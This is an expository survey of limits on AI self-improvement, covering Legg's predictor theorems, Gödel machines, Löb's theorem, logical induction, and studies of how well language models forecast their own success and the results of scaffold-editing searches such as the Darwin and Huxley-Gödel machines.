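A system that predicts its own choices fails in the same way if something makes it do the opposite of what it predicts. Most forecasts don't make themselves wrong like this, even when they affect the outcome. Suppose a program gets more computing time if it forecasts a higher test score for itself, and the extra time raises its score. If a forecast of F leads to a score of 60 + 0.2F, then a forecast of 75 leads to a score of 75. The row of digits allows no such solution because each digit has only two possible values and always takes the one that wasn't predicted. The program could also forecast a range, such as 70 to 80, without knowing how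 it will answer any single question.

### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit on how much a system can improve as a predictor by working out mathematically which designs are best, even if it has unlimited time, memory and data. In his model, a predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it, so 010101… has very low complexity.

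Because of diagonalisation, no predictor can learn every sequence that a program can write. Legg therefore considers predictors that learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, and proves that they exist for every n. There are finitely many programs of up to n bits, and some number of them, h, go on writing digits forever. A predictor with h built in can run all the programs side by side and stop waiting for the stuck ones once h programs have written enough digits. It then follows one that agrees with the data so far. But no general method can calculate h, so the proof doesn't show how to build the predictor.

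These predictors can't be simple. Any predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself, since a program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 500 bits, so it cannot learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits, for example. A simple predictor may still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros.

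Legg's last theorem limits what can be proved about predictors within a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system, there is a value of n above which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to n, even when the predictor does.

To see why, let n be a million and suppose that such a proof exists. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves this about some predictor, and print that predictor. The program must contain the formal system and the number n. Writing down n takes only about 20 bits, so if everything else takes 1,000 bits, the program is about 1,020 bits long. But it prints a predictor that needs about a million bits, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 bits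 for reasonable formal systems, about the size of 125 letters of ordinary computer text.

A system that accepts a new predictor only with a proof of its power will therefore get stuck at some level. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends this to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict the rewards. Experiments avoid the limit because they establish much less. Someone can run two predictors on the same data and keep the one with fewer errors without proving anything about all sequences. They might even find one of the unprovably powerful predictors, though no finite number of tests could confirm this.

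The theorem also concerns a far stronger guarantee than anyone is likely to need. Legg shows that one fixed, simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to calculate. A sequence that needs a complex predictor must therefore have infinitely many digits that take at least 2^n steps. If the hundredth digit is one of them, it takes more than 10^30 steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second. The simple predictor is far too slow to use, but its existence shows that only sequences nobody could generate in practice require a complex one. For real data, speed and the amount of data probably limit prediction long before provability does.

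### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a system that relies on proof anyway. It may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works roughly like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a proof searcher.
2. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about the environment, and its utility function, which counts the time it spends on searching as a cost. A program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs print their own code.
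3. The proof searcher tries out many small programs. Each may propose a rewrite and try to derive a proof about it from the axioms.
4. A rewrite qualifies only if there is a proof that

   expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching on

5. The machine then switches. The rewrite can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

To meet the condition in step 4, a proof that switching is better must account for all the rewrites the machine might find later if it kept searching, since one of them might be even better. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows directly from this requirement. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for another. In the three-part landscape where local search got stuck at 111, a Gödel machine would not move to 111 if its axioms implied that it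 would do better by waiting for 100.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, and a machine that never changes also satisfies it. The theorem also depends on the axioms, which can be consistent but wrong. For example, the puzzle-solving program could use axioms in which a search's chance of success was far too high to prove that the search was worthwhile.

The Gödel machine avoids part of Kruel's argument because its searcher, like evolution, can try a design without any concept of what the design does. The machine still faces the other difficulty Kruel raises, recognising a good design, because it has to prove from its present axioms that the design is good.

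Some of these proofs are easy because the machine needs to show only which option is better, not how much either is worth. If a small change doubles the speed of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth making, even if the exact benefit is unknown. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine whose starting program spends a very long time on preparations when it could get rewards just by pressing a lever. A short proof may show that it should stop preparing and press the lever.

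Proofs about large gains are harder to find. The searcher divides its time among small programs according to the probability assigned to each, and longer programs usually get much less. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, all equally likely at each step. A program of five instructions gets 1/100,000 of the time, so if it takes 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the searcher needs about 100 million steps in total. A program of twelve instructions with the same running time needs about a million billion. The machine could rewrite the searcher to make it faster, but it first has to find a proof that this would help.

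Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and the usefulness of a rewrite may be one of them. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. This seems wrong if it means that humans can't improve things without proof. OpenAI relied on a fitted curve when it trained GPT-4, and self-improving agents that use testing instead of proof also keep changes that nobody has proved useful. Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* in 2006, three years after the original proposal, that no practical Gödel machine existed yet.

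### Approving an equally strong successor

A rewritten system may rewrite itself again, or do other things that the old version cannot foresee. By Vinge's principle, the old version can't check each of a more intelligent successor's decisions in advance. It could reason about those decisions in general terms if it could prove that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both versions use the same formal system, the old one cannot in general prove the second claim.

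This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and let S be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S is true".
2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does so. Putting the two together, it can prove S. T can itself establish that a proof of L would lead to a proof of S.
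3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". With step 2, T can prove "if T proves L, then S is true".
4. But this is L. So T proves L, and by step 2 it also proves S.

T can therefore prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. If T is consistent, it cannot prove "0 = 1", so it cannot prove this implication when S is "0 = 1".

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for a system that approves successors by proof. Suppose a successor has a million possible actions and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The old version, which also uses T, can prove that the successor will not act without such a proof. To approve the successor, it must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions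 it can prove safe itself, so it would have to do the successor's work in advance.

The old version can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T1 be T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. A system that uses T10 can approve a successor that uses T9, but after ten generations the added axioms run out. This is an odd arrangement for a system trying to become more capable. The old version could also require a proof for each action, since checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, but then it has to stay in charge and check every action.

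A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty if a rewrite lets the new version make further changes by proof from the same axioms. It may still be able to approve a rewrite that carries out the same steps faster, because it can compare the two versions step by step without assuming that everything they prove is true. Rewrites that change how the system thinks are harder to approve, and they also seem the most likely to lead to a new level of capability.

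### Trust without certainty

People rarely demand proof that their future judgements will be correct. They expect to know more next year and give some weight to what they will think then. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, which makes this kind of trust possible for machines too.

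*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it thinks. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 50% will buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents. The prices must not allow any trader with a reasonably fast strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept missing a pattern that such a trader could spot, the trader could exploit it forever, so the reasoner has to learn the pattern. The longer paper behind this work, *Logical Induction* (2016), gives an algorithm that meets the condition.

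The reasoner also learns to predict its own probabilities, including in cases like the row of digits that contradicts its predictor. Garrabrant and colleagues ask what you should think of the claim "at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". Becoming confident in the claim makes it false, and becoming confident that it is false makes it true. The reasoner's probability for claims like this settles so close to 80% that the reasoner can't tell whether it will be above or below. It still learns to offer odds on these claims that nobody can exploit.

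The reasoner can trust its future probabilities in a way that Löb's theorem forbids for proofs. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it now gives the statement at least about 90%. This self-trust theorem allows the reasoner to know its future probability only approximately. With exact knowledge, it could learn that it will give a probability of 81% to the claim "the reasoner will give this claim a probability below 80%." The claim would then be false, so the reasoner should ignore its later opinion. If its axioms are consistent, the reasoner also becomes confident that they won't produce a contradiction within any stated amount of computing, although it cannot prove that they never will.

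These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good bounds on how long that is. The algorithm also wastes computing power and doesn't make decisions. A more basic limitation for capability gains is that the theorem covers a reasoner's trust in the same algorithm after more thinking, but not its trust in a successor with a different design.

Demski and colleagues consider agents that maximise expected utility and can rewrite their own decision procedures. They assume that results depend only on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. Any plan that includes a rewrite then has an equally valuable alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without one. An agent that chooses its whole plan in advance therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because no powerful agent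 could work out its response to every situation in advance.

An agent that makes each decision as it comes may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, telling it which round it is but erasing its memory of the first choice before the second. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and mixing colors pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red in the other round, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. A rewrite that made it press green both times would earn twice as much as pressing red twice. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", then look for better assumptions. Their model also leaves out thinking time, so it can't represent a rewrite that makes the agent faster. It mainly covers whether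 an agent will keep its way of making decisions, and hardly addresses the value of becoming more capable.

### Gains that need outside information

A system that doesn't require proof can rewrite itself in any way, but it still can't produce information it has no way to obtain. Lu (2026) examines this limit in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. Lu treats an agent as a finite store of code and data that includes its solver, its tests and the program that improves them. The agent can consult a fixed source of answers, A, and every step of every revision must be a computation that uses only the store and A. The agent's reach is the set of all yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to A can answer correctly on every input, with no limit on time or memory.

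Lu proves that self-revision never extends this reach, even if the agent rewrites the program that does the rewriting, because a single unchanging program could simulate the agent's whole history, including all the revisions, and give the same answers. So no version of the agent can solve the halting problem for programs that use A, that is, decide for every such program whether it will ever stop. A fixed set of training data doesn't extend the reach either, because a programmer could have written the same data into the simulating program from the start.

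This excludes much less than it may seem to. Any ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, so AlphaZero's reach was the same before and after it learned to play well. Nearly all of what people call becoming more capable happens within a fixed reach, probably including the levels Kruel had in mind. Lu states that the theorem puts no ceiling on practical improvement. For example, an agent can keep adding answers to a lookup table and answer more and more questions quickly without extending its reach.

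Lu's other results concern when a learner that asks a teacher questions can know it no longer needs the teacher. Suppose the teacher has a secret rule that picks some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers 1 if an odd number of the picked digits are 1s. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 always leaves two of the eight possible rules, because the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5. Asking about 3, 5 and 1 leaves only one, and the learner can then answer correctly for every number without the teacher. But it can be certain of this only because it knows what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general method can extract such knowledge from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidate rules.

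Certainty is much harder to reach than a low error rate when the learner cannot choose its questions. Lu simulated 600 tasks in which 99% of the questions came from a restricted set. A learner that stopped once its error rate was very probably below 2% could do without the teacher in 91% of the tasks, and its average error was then about 0.3%. A learner that waited for certainty could do without the teacher in only 5% of the tasks before reaching its question limit. A learner that knew which questions to ask reached certainty every time, after 12 questions on average, while the one that accepted a low error rate used about 950.

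Some information has to come from outside the agent. If two situations look identical to it but require different answers, no rule can be right in both, however long the agent thinks or however often it rewrites itself. In Lu's example, a person secretly chooses one of two goals, and the agent needs a message from that person because nothing else it can observe depends on the choice. In other cases, an instrument or another program may be able to supply the missing information, so Lu does not conclude that self-improving systems always need people.

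This is a more precise version of Littman's view that improvement depends on trying things in the world. If two theories fit all the data so far, but a new battery material would work under one and fail under the other, a system cannot tell which is right by redesigning itself. It needs a measurement for which the theories predict different results. That may take years or a single afternoon, and a more capable system might be better at finding the quick test.

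## How well AI systems predict their own abilities and improvements

Even a quick test takes time and money, so a system benefits from a good guess at the result beforehand. Researchers can measure how accurate such guesses are by asking an AI model for a prediction and comparing it with the test result. The simplest prediction is whether the model can solve a task that somebody has already described.

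### Whether a model can solve a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model gave the probability that it would solve a task, and separately tried to solve it. All of them were overconfident, solving fewer tasks than their probabilities implied. Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

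An overconfident model can still give useful forecasts. Suppose it solves 60% of the tasks to which it assigns a 90% chance of success, and 20% of those to which it assigns 70%. Anyone with a record of its past results can then correct its 90% to 60% and its 70% to 20%. If it assigns 80% to every task, the record provides only its average success rate. Overconfidence therefore matters less than whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the tasks it solves than to those it fails. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested scored above 0.5.

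Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder tasks, 100 software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Each model estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. It did so once after reading the existing code, and again after seeing the agent's finished solution:

| | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
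|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution did not help the models tell successes from failures. With only 100 tasks, the drop in AUROC could be due to chance, but it occurred for all three models. Plausible solutions may have reassured the models even when they were wrong. On one task, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. After seeing a tidy solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

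The models were less overconfident when told to look for bugs first. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so it added no information. A standard statistical correction of that model's original estimates removed the overconfidence more effectively.

Overconfidence reduces a model's earnings when it must pay for failures. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in sequence. Each paid $1 if the model solved a task and cost it $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as its failures added up, and it earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time,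 and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. The models' decisions were mostly sensible given their stated probabilities of success, so the losses came from errors in those probabilities.

Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for its stated confidence c at each step of a task according to

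reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. This makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.43. In recorded attempts at a simulated shopping task, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85, and in two text-based game environments it rose from 0.52 to 0.68 and from 0.58 to 0.72.

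Part of this gain may come from the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output, rather than from foresight. A formula that used only those two measures scored between 0.79 and 0.86, because late steps are more common in failing attempts. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81. In live attempts, the model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. The first skill is more useful for a system deciding whether to start a task.

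All these forecasts concern single tasks of a familiar type. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to rate their skill at a whole type of prediction from a description of it, and found the ratings comparatively unreliable. The researchers couldn't safely infer a model's skill from a related test either, because a model that predicted some facts about people in a dataset well often did badly on another fact about the same people. Predicting skill at a whole type of task is closer to predicting how good a system would be at something new, and even the models' present abilities were hard to predict in this way.

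### Whether a research idea will work

Predicting the effect of a change to an AI system is harder than predicting success at a task, and human experts are not very good at it either. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared how well experts and a language model could pick which of two research ideas had done better on a set of tests. For 45 difficult pairs about language processing, 25 experts worked in groups of five and spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction. They picked the better idea in 22 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. A language model that had trained on the results of earlier pairs and could look up papers picked it in 29.

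Getting 29 of 45 pairs right is only slightly better than luck might produce. The trained system was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas. These results are stronger evidence that it had learned something. Without the training, the best models of early 2025 did no better than chance, even when they could look up the same papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same task.

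Newer models have some of this skill without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing programs that had entered machine-learning competitions, such as adding a second model and averaging the two predictions. AI models proposed and implemented the ideas, half of them meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models predicted each new score from the old score, the code and the edit. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its R², the share of variation that its predictions and the real results had in common, was 0.49, compared with 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3, the weakest model.

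If predictions and results roughly follow a bell curve, an R² of 0.49 means that the idea Opus 5.5 rates highest will on average bring √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea, measured from the average idea. But accuracy for Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.94 on detecting abusive comments to 0.39 on recognising dog breeds, and for GPT-6 Astra it fell as low as 0.02. Ideas that all aim to improve a program may also be harder to tell apart than a mixture that includes attempts to make it worse.

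Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. The conclusion is true but slightly misleading, because a forecaster who can foresee only part of what causes a change should predict less than the largest changes that occur. Someone choosing an experiment needs to know the actual change that follows a given prediction, which can be calculated from the published numbers. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain was about 0.8 on average, and for the other models it was 0.6 to 0.7. All five models therefore somewhat overestimated the gains from the ideas they rated highest.

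Claude Opus 5 predicted which changes to language models would work best much more accurately when it had records of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. They asked the model to rank changes whose results it had not seen, then compared its ranking with the true one using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across five research projects, the average correlation rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with records from the same project.

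Records from other projects also raised the average, from 0.63 to 0.73 in a second set of five projects, even though the model had seen no results from the project it was predicting. In one project, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the worst model with records (0.64) did better than the best model without them (0.62). Longer reasoning made much less difference than records did.

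This suggests that a system that keeps good records could carry some of what it learns into a new project. But the five projects in the second set were closely related, since they all trained language models with 100 million to 190 million parameters. Even among such similar projects, an idea that helps one can hurt another. Changes to Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, had mostly improved the other models, so a simple statistical rule that copied the results of similar experiments predicted a gain for the Nanochat model. Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse, using general knowledge and no records.

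### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, distinguish self-improving agents that update their underlying language model from those that update their scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model). Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo.

The system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine* changes only the scaffold. Unlike the original Gödel machine, it tests its changes instead of proving that they are worthwhile. It starts with one programming agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats four steps:

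1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high test scores and few children. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent.
2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and edits a copy of its own code to add it.
3. The system tests this child on programming problems, starting with ten and adding more if the child does well.
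4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which has problems in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Its new features included better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step in which it reviews proposed solutions. The underlying model did not change, so the gain all came from the scaffold.

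This loop requires very little forecasting, because a test determines whether each change was good. But favouring parents with high scores makes sense only if agents that are good at programming also tend to have good descendants. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption and justify it on the grounds that editing an agent's code is itself a programming task. That is plausible, though fixing a reported fault is not the same as deciding which new feature to build.

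### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and found it weak. They define an agent's potential as the expected score of the best agent that its family line will contain by the end of the search. To estimate it, they pool the test results of the agent and all its descendants so far:

estimated potential = tests passed by the family / tests taken by the family

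Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 10 and 8, while agent B passes 9 and its children pass 13 and 14. A is the better parent by its own score, 60% against 45%, but B is better when the children's results are included, with 36 passes out of 60 against A's 30.

The system uses Thompson sampling to choose the next parent agent. For each family, it draws a random number from a distribution whose average is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of passes and f the number of failures. This average is the probability of passing the next test under Laplace's rule of succession. The highest draw determines the choice. The draws vary more for families with few tests, so one of these families sometimes gets the highest draw even though another has a higher average.

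After each search, the researchers compared the ratings that different methods gave to an agent with the best score among its descendants. SICA, or Self-Improving Coding Agent, is another system that chooses parents by their own performance. The weighted correlations count a rating more heavily if it rests on more tests:

| | SWE-bench subset, weighted | SWE-bench subset, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
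|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score predicted its descendants' performance poorly, and its family's record did better. The gap depends on the weighting, though, and is small on SWE-bench without weights. The comparison also favors the family method, which uses some descendants' results to predict those of others. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant, so the rating did not include the answer, but it still included that branch's relatives. A new agent has neither test results nor descendants, so the method has no data to use.

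Their paper also proves a theorem, which states that anyone who knew every agent's true potential could reproduce the decisions of the original Gödel machine. It makes four assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's chance of passing one doesn't depend on when it takes it or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

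These assumptions remove much of the original problem's difficulty, since the original machine has only one life and must count the time it spends searching. The theorem also concerns the true potential, so it provides no guarantee for the estimate. It shows why the true potential would be worth knowing, but a system still has to estimate it by producing descendants and testing them.

In practice, the method saved processor time. With the same number of tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score on 60 SWE-bench problems from 40% to 56.7% in 517 processor hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 1,231 hours and reached 53.3%, a difference of only two problems. In a longer search on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improvements carried over to a stronger model and a partly different set of problems, where the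 resulting scaffold scored 57.3%, compared with 56.7% for the best agent that humans had designed.

A long search may produce good descendants of an agent just by making more attempts, so they don't prove that the agent has become better at improving agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same agent. The results so far are mixed. In one system, the self-improved improver was better when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5. In another, an AI-discovered improver and a human-engineered one finished at 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs each, a result the system's developers called inconclusive.

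### The Mendel Gödel Machine

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley method of choosing parents but changes how a parent decides what to edit. In the earlier systems, an agent looks at one failed attempt at one task. In the Mendel version, it can also compare its attempts at two tasks to find a shared weakness, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another family line to see what the other did differently. The archive already contains these attempts, so the comparisons require no further tests.

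Suppose a task fails because one of the six scaffold parts it depends on is faulty. An agent that looks only at this failure has a one in six chance of picking the faulty part. If a second task also fails and shares only two of those parts with the first, the fault probably lies in one of those two, and the chance of picking it rises to one in two.

Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely, but their proof assumes a simplified model in which each part of the scaffold is right or wrong regardless of the others. This is like the NK landscape with K = 0, which has a single peak. The parts of real scaffolds interact. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that helps in one setup and confuses the agent in another. When parts interact, fixing the one that looks faulty may make the scaffold worse.

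The experimental results are better evidence than the proof. On Polyglot, the system raised the score of an agent built on the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The design space therefore contained a far better programming agent than the average one it began with. Anyone extrapolating from the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 16.5 points on the same benchmark would have badly underestimated this gain of 42.5 points.

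### Scoring an edit before testing it

All three machines have to build and test an agent to learn whether an edit was good. Testing is the main expense, so even a forecast slightly better than a guess can save a lot. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), a language model reads the code of two agents and picks the one that looks better, without seeing test results. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 problems costs $6 and takes 2.6 hours of processor time.

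The system turns these verdicts into ratings with the formula

chance that A beats B = θA / (θA + θB)

where θA and θB are the strengths of the two agents. With a change of scale, this is the Elo formula from chess. The search then favours agents with high ratings as parents, even before their tests have finished. On Polyglot it reached 35.1% after 30 rounds, and between 32.0% and 35.6% in three repeats, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% after 80. This is only indirect evidence that the verdicts are accurate, because Fu and colleagues also used a different model to write the edits and ran more of the work in parallel.

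Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, measured such forecasts more directly. Their method first proposes 96 edits to the scaffold and labels each with its success rate over four rounds of 16 test problems. It describes an edit by nine numbers. One is the parent's success rate, and the other eight are a compressed summary of the text of the edit, which a standard program produces without running any code. A linear formula then predicts the label:

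score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ to x₉ are the nine numbers, and the method fits b and the weights w₁ to w₉ to the 96 labels. After that the formula stays fixed. At each of 24 steps, the system proposes eight new edits, scores them and tests only the highest-scoring one.

The scores were weak predictors, with a rank correlation of between 0.18 and 0.34 with the measured success rates on edits held back from the fitting. A weak score is still useful for choosing among eight edits. If the quality of edits follows a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The edit with the highest score is on average about 0.26 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation is 0.18, and about 0.48 if it is 0.34.

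This is clearest at the first step of the search, where all eight edits have the same parent and only their text distinguishes them. Testing whichever edit came first produced an agent no better on average than the starting one. Testing the edit with the highest score produced an agent that solved 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points more of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

The table gives the share of held-out problems that the final agent solved, averaged over 12 runs, with the standard deviation between runs. HumanEval+ consists of short Python problems:

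| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3 ± 2.2 | 57.4 ± 2.8 | 81.2 ± 2.3 | 22.0 ± 2.5 |
| Best of the 96 labelled edits | 85.1 ± 3.7 | 60.6 ± 4.3 | 82.8 ± 2.5 | 24.2 ± 2.6 |
| Score from the parent's success rate only | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 4.5 | 84.2 ± 2.7 | 23.0 ± 2.9 |
| Huxley-Gödel method | 86.5 ± 4.7 | 64.0 ± 3.9 | 85.1 ± 2.4 | 25.7 ± 2.9 |
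| Full score | 86.6 ± 2.8 | 65.2 ± 4.2 | 87.0 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 4.0 |

The full score came first in every column, but its lead over the Huxley-Gödel method could be due to chance. On HumanEval+, the lead was 1.92 points with GPT-4o, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to 4.70, and almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Polyglot, the leads were 1.2 and 2.7 points, but neither is clearly real because the results varied so much between runs. The evidence that the text of an edit contains useful information is stronger. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the full score beat the version that used only the parent's success rate by 2.83 points, with an interval from 0.65 to 5.01.

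Every method ran the same number of tests. On HumanEval+, labelling the 96 edits used 72% of them, so the full score had enough left to test only 24 new agents, while the Huxley-Gödel method tested 176. The full score still did about as well, which suggests that the forecasts justified the tests used for labelling. Forecasting might help more in a longer search, because the labelling happens only once, but the formula could also become less accurate as the agents grow less like the ones it learned from.

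### What these systems keep fixed

The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines do not change the underlying model's weights, which limits what they can gain. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a fixed model rewrite its own scaffold for several text-based games. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four moderately difficult games, but not at all in NetHack, which is very hard. The model played NetHack too poorly for a better scaffold to help, and its scores provided little information to guide the search. Zhou also cites work from 2026 which found that searches like these can fit a scaffold too closely to its test problems, and may do no better than giving the original agent more attempts.

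The benchmark and the rules of the search usually stay fixed too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for proposing improvements, and the system could not change them. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that part editable, so an agent can also improve how it improves itself. But according to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the main experiments in *Hyperagents* still use a fixed set of tasks and a fixed outer procedure for testing and selecting agents.

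A fixed test lets these systems identify a useful design that nobody described beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could add a reviewing step without the researchers thinking of it first, because the test measured the step's effect. This works as long as the design raises a score that the system already measures and each test takes only minutes or hours.

These forecasts all concerned known kinds of change. The linear formula was fitted to 96 edits to one simple scaffold, and those edits don't show how it would rate a completely different kind of change. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested had been trained on many descriptions of techniques like averaging two predictions, but no such descriptions exist for a technique that nobody has invented. Wang, Liu and colleagues applied their forecasts to new projects, but they only predicted changes to familiar kinds of language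 model.

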